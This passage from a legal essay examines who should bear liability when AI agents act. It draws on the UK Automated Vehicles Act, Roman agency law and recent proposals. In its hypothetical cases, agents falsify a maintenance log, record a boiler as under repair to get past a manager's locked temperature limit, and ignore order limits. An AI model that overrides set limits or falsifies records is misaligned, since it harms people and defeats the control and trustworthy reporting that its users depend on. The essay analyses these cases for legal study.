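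SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that every authorised self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for how it drives and is named on a public register. If the car can travel with nobody able to take control, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. Anyone who uses such a car without that oversight, or permits someone else to, commits an offence unless they can prove that they didn't know and couldn't reasonably have known. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains that insurers compensate accident victims under a 2018 statute.

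The scheme depends on clear boundaries. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024* says that each authorisation must specify how a feature switches on and off, where and in what circumstances it may drive, and whether it needs a user-in-charge. For any offence, a court would therefore have a definite question to answer, namely whether an authorised feature was driving at that moment.

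A court probably won't answer that question for some time. The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but the definition of a user-in-charge did not take effect that day, and an official version of the text marks the whole authorisation scheme as "prospective". *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), which the transport technology association ITS UK published in September, concerns the government's draft safety principles for authorising vehicles, so those principles were still in draft more than two years after the Act passed. The immunity cannot protect anyone until vehicles have been authorised.

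### Moving responsibility from user to developer

Interface's *AI Agents, Liability and Lessons from the Automated Vehicles Act* (2025), a think-tank briefing, proposes extending the idea to AI agents. It sorts agents into five levels by the range of tasks they handle, who decides when and how they act, and what outside tools they can reach. At the lowest levels, an agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, and its user bears most of the liability. At the highest, it decides and acts almost alone, and more of the liability moves to its developers, including whoever built the model and whoever connected it to its tools.

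The briefing is inconsistent about where responsibility starts to shift. In its summary, the shift starts at Level 3, but in its main text, users remain liable up to Level 3 and responsibility moves away from them at Levels 4 and 5. This matters because businesses probably most want the agents in the middle, such as one that works alone but asks before it spends money.

Interface expects the scale to improve design. If developers of Level 5 agents faced a stricter standard of care, or even liability without fault, they might build in more points at which users can intervene. Courts could also use the levels to decide what to expect of a reasonable user, since a user isn't careless for failing to use a control that the agent doesn't have.

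One weakness of the scale is that a level covers everything an agent does, whereas immunity under the British statute depends on what was happening at the moment of the offence. A court that used the agent's level to attribute both a falsified maintenance log and a refund that the manager ordered would get one of them wrong.

Interface acknowledges other limits to the comparison. Cars do one kind of thing in a fairly restricted setting, and the state checks them before they go on the road, whereas AI agents do many kinds of things without any authority approving them first. Researchers also lack a reliable way to measure an agent's autonomy, which depends on its tools and interface as well as its abilities.

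### Five signs of intention

In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay start from intention rather than autonomy. They argue that the law has never treated intention as merely a fact about someone's state of mind. Courts infer it from conduct, hold people to contracts they say they made as a joke, and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. So a court can treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether the agent really intends anything.

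Gervais and Nay separate three issues that people often conflate when debating AI. *Status* concerns whether an AI system is a legal person with rights and duties. *Attribution* concerns whether the law treats the system's conduct as intentional and which people are responsible for it. *Governance* concerns how society manages the risk and compensates victims, for example through regulation and insurance. They would deny AI systems legal personhood but still attribute the systems' conduct to the people behind them.

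Five factors would guide a court in treating an agent's conduct as intentional:

- autonomy and initiative, meaning how far the agent chose its own means or strategy
- persistence, meaning whether it kept pursuing a goal when it met obstacles
- reliance, meaning whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- opacity, meaning whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what it did
- the setting, with a lower threshold in fields such as health and finance or where children use the system

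Gervais and Nay tested the second factor by making agents' tasks fail in one way after another. In fifty trials, no agent drifted from its goal, even when it gave up. Some agents switched programming languages or wrote their own cryptographic code, which nothing in their prompts had suggested.

Gervais and Nay argue that the law can treat an agent's conduct as intentional without effectively making the agent a person, because attribution works one legal field at a time. Conduct that counts as intentional in tort need not count as intentional in criminal law. Attribution also gives the agent no rights, and a human being or a company still pays.

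That answers the worry about status, but the five factors don't identify who is responsible for the act. The agent that recorded the hotel boiler as under repair to get round a locked minimum temperature scores highly on the first two factors, because it chose its own means and worked past an obstacle. A court might call the shutdown intentional, but it still wouldn't know whether to attribute that intention to the manager, who had locked the temperature to prevent this, or to the provider. Gervais and Nay say that responsibility should follow what each party decided: developers shape the system's behaviour, deployers choose its setting and safeguards, integrators fit it into a workflow, and users decide how far to rely on it. That is sensible, but the five factors do little to help a court apply it. Degrees of will could fill this gap, because they measure each person's connection to the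 act rather than how purposeful the machine looks.

### Would people profit from knowing less?

Like the control test in Yao's framework, a graded rule might reward people for saying little. The manager would also have a reason to avoid reading the accounts and to buy the most independent agent on the market. Interface describes the same danger at its Level 5, where users might deploy an agent carelessly because they expect to be "off the hook".

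This defeats a simple version of the rule, in which less will always means less liability, but neither existing scheme works that way. A Roman master who told everyone to deal with his slave Stichus as they pleased was liable in full, although he knew nothing about any particular deal. The British user-in-charge is not responsible for how the car drives itself, but is responsible for setting off in one that is obviously dangerous. Under both rules, responsibility depends on the last real decision the person made and how much that decision allowed to happen.

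The law should therefore treat a wide permission as a choice with wide consequences, not as a weak choice. A manager who writes "do whatever it takes to cut the energy bill" specifies less than one who sets a minimum temperature, but she accepts a wider range of outcomes. Deliberate ignorance shouldn't protect her either. If the provider sends her a monthly list of unusual actions and she arranges for it to be thrown away unread, she should answer for whatever she would have learned from it.

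Part of the problem remains, because someone who is vague on purpose leaves the same record as someone who is too busy to be specific. A court can ask whether the person stood to gain from not knowing, as it does with people who buy suspiciously cheap goods, but it will sometimes get the answer wrong.

### The nearest human

The opposite danger is that a graded rule would punish people who supervise an agent in name only. In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to *Operational Agency*, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. They later charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault for watching her phone, but she had not designed the job, which consisted of watching an empty road in case something went wrong.

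Approval and supervised delegation rank high among the degrees of will, so a rule based on rank alone would shift liability towards whoever approved or supervised the action. Companies could then protect themselves by hiring someone to give approval. Interface's incentive for developers to add points of intervention could have the same effect, since adding a confirmation prompt costs much less than building a safer agent. Anthropic's experiment with its testers suggests that such prompts may give little protection.

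The transition demand suggests a remedy. Even in the driver's seat, a British user-in-charge becomes responsible again only after the car has warned her and she has had time to respond. For AI agents, the law could require a warning that describes the act in plain terms, enough time to consider it, and a working way to refuse. If any of these were missing, a court would treat the act as one the person never approved, even if the log recorded an approval.

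People may stop reading even good warnings if they get too many. A rule for agents would therefore have to consider the number of prompts as well as their wording, while the rule for cars only needs to consider the wording. The party that chose how many prompts to send should bear that risk.

### Proving what someone willed

A court would have to establish facts about the manager's mind, such as whether she read a proposal before accepting it or noticed the noise refunds in the accounts. She has an incentive to describe these facts in whatever way helps her, and the provider usually holds the logs. A law that made large sums depend on such facts could produce long trials and unreliable verdicts.

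Both existing schemes avoid most of this by relying on outward signs. Justinian's *Digest* allows a master to give an order by letter, by messenger or in front of a witness, and it treats his signature on the slave's written contract as an order. The British statute depends on whether a feature was on and whether a demand had expired, which a car can record to the second. The statute also requires anyone who claims the immunity in criminal proceedings to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. If they argue that the car breached its authorisation in the relevant way, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

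A rule for AI agents could divide the burden of proof the same way. The user would have to show what limits she set, which is easy if she wrote them down. The provider would have to show that its agent stayed within them or asked her clearly before exceeding them. Signed mandates already supply some of this evidence for purchases. Gervais and Nay would also let courts draw conclusions against a defendant who controlled a system and can't explain what it did. That would encourage good records, but if nobody can explain a large model's behaviour, the rule comes close to holding its provider liable without fault.

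The drawback of this approach is a coarser scale. Courts could fairly reliably tell a written limit from no limit, and an act that the agent announced from one it didn't. They would have much more trouble telling an attentive approval from an inattentive one. The six degrees may still be useful for thinking about a case, even if courts don't treat them as six separate legal categories.

### Paying the victim

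A guest in hospital with pneumonia needs money for her treatment whether the manager commanded the lower temperature, tolerated it or never heard of it. If her compensation fell with the degree of the manager's will, she would receive the least when the agent had behaved most strangely. She would also have to wait while the hotel and the provider argued about what the manager had meant.

The objection is right about victims, so their claims should not depend on the grading. British insurers are supposed to pay people injured by self-driving cars and then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. Interface recommends something similar for AI agents. In the hotel's case, an insurer would pay the guest and then examine the permission. If the agent got round the locked minimum temperature, the insurer would recover the money from the provider. If the system offered a minimum but the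 manager never set one, the hotel and its insurer would bear most of the cost.

This works only if somebody buys the insurance. Drivers have long had to buy it, but requiring it for every household agent that orders groceries would be excessive. A legislature could start with agents that control dangerous equipment or act for businesses. Gervais and Nay also suggest funds that several companies pay into, which could cover victims when there is no insurer or the responsible company has closed. Unlike the guest, lenders and suppliers choose whom to deal with and can ask about limits beforehand, so it is less unfair to let the scope of a permission reduce what they recover.

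### Is autonomy the right thing to measure?

Perhaps it is a mistake to call machines autonomous. People tend to explain an event by the character of whoever seems to be acting and to overlook the circumstances that shaped the act. With an AI system, the circumstances explain nearly all of its behaviour, since people chose the training data, the learning method, the task and the tools. Most people can't predict how a tax authority will rule on a complicated return, but they don't conclude that the tax code has a will of its own. Likewise, an AI system's behaviour may be impossible to follow, but that doesn't make the system independent.

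How lawmakers and judges describe software can affect legal results. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" who pay for the damage they cause. By 2020 it had dropped the idea, although the technology had not become less advanced, on the grounds that what AI systems do is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Courts have also disagreed about whether Google publishes defamatory search results. Some judges found that it didn't, stressing that robots had assembled the results without human input. An Australian judge found that Google had intended to publish them, because people had designed the system to produce such results. Differences in the facts, such as whether anyone had complained to Google first, explain part of the disagreement, but the description of the software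 seems to have mattered too.

This criticism counts against any scale that grades the machine, including Interface's levels and the first of Gervais and Nay's factors. A company could call an agent a mere tool to claim credit for the agent's work, and call the same agent an independent actor to avoid blame. The criticism applies less to the degrees of will, because they grade what a person chose, knew and could have stopped. A court can apply them without deciding whether the agent is autonomous.

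But the criticism can be taken too far. People built every part of the agent that ordered the towels, yet none of them chose 4,000 towels, and knowing that some humans are responsible doesn't identify which ones. The claim that a system can't go beyond its program was also more convincing for earlier software, such as a formula that scores offenders by their previous convictions. An agent that writes new code to get past an obstacle is still following its training, but its makers may have foreseen that step no better than its user did.

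### What each degree could decide

A workable rule would use the degrees of will for some purposes and ignore them for others. The following scheme combines the law, experiments and proposals discussed so far, but does not itself appear in any statute or published proposal. The hotel manager is the user in this scheme.

| Degree | Attribution: is it her act? | Fault: what should a court examine? | Punishment: what could justify it? | Recourse: when should the provider reimburse her? | What the degree should not decide |
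|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Yes | Her choice of the act | The same state of mind as if she had acted by hand | If the agent did something other than what she ordered | That she foresaw every consequence |
| Approval | Yes, as far as the proposal described it | Whether she had time to read it and should have refused | What she understood, or took care not to find out | If the proposal was misleading or buried among too many others | That a click proves she read it |
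| Supervised delegation | Yes, for ordinary steps towards the goal | How she watched, and whether she could have stopped it | Letting a harm continue that she saw and could stop | If the agent hid its work or acted too fast to stop | That being present gave her control |
| Standing permission | Yes, within its limits and purpose | How she chose, tested and reviewed the limits | A serious risk that she knew of when she gave the permission | If the agent ignored a limit, or offered no way to set an obvious one | That she chose this particular act |
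| Toleration | Yes, from when she knew and could have stopped it | Her failure to step in | Knowingly leaving others in a danger she had created | Mainly for losses before she knew | That the earlier acts were hers too |
| Act outside permission | No, though she may still have to answer for it | Her decision to use the agent, and the safeguards she chose | Only a crime in how she set it up or left it running | In most cases, unless her own carelessness led to it | That the victim goes unpaid |

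Further down the table, the act is less clearly the manager's, and her claim against the provider is generally stronger. But the punishment doesn't always get lighter. Toleration can deserve a heavier punishment than standing permission, as in the hot-water case. A single score for each degree, with liability falling steadily from top to bottom, would not reflect this.

The attribution column also has a limited use. It describes how far she willed the act, which can help divide the loss between her and the provider, but it shouldn't defeat the claim of an outsider who couldn't see what she had permitted. In the towel case, an innocent wholesaler could still collect his €20,000 under a rule like the Model Law's, and the degrees would matter only when the hotel tried to recover money from the provider. If the manager had set a limit of 500 towels and the agent ignored it, the provider should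 bear most of the €17,500 cost of the other 3,500. If the system had offered her a limit and she left the box empty, the hotel should bear most of it. If the agent had placed a similar order the month before, and she had noticed and done nothing, the hotel should bear nearly all of it.

Such a claim would be worth little if the provider's standard terms excluded it. Interface notes that businesses which deploy AI often bear more than their share of the legal burden because they have less bargaining power than the companies that supply it. If a legislature wanted liability to depend on the degree of human will, it would therefore have to restrict terms that pass the cost of an agent's unauthorised acts from the provider back to the customer.
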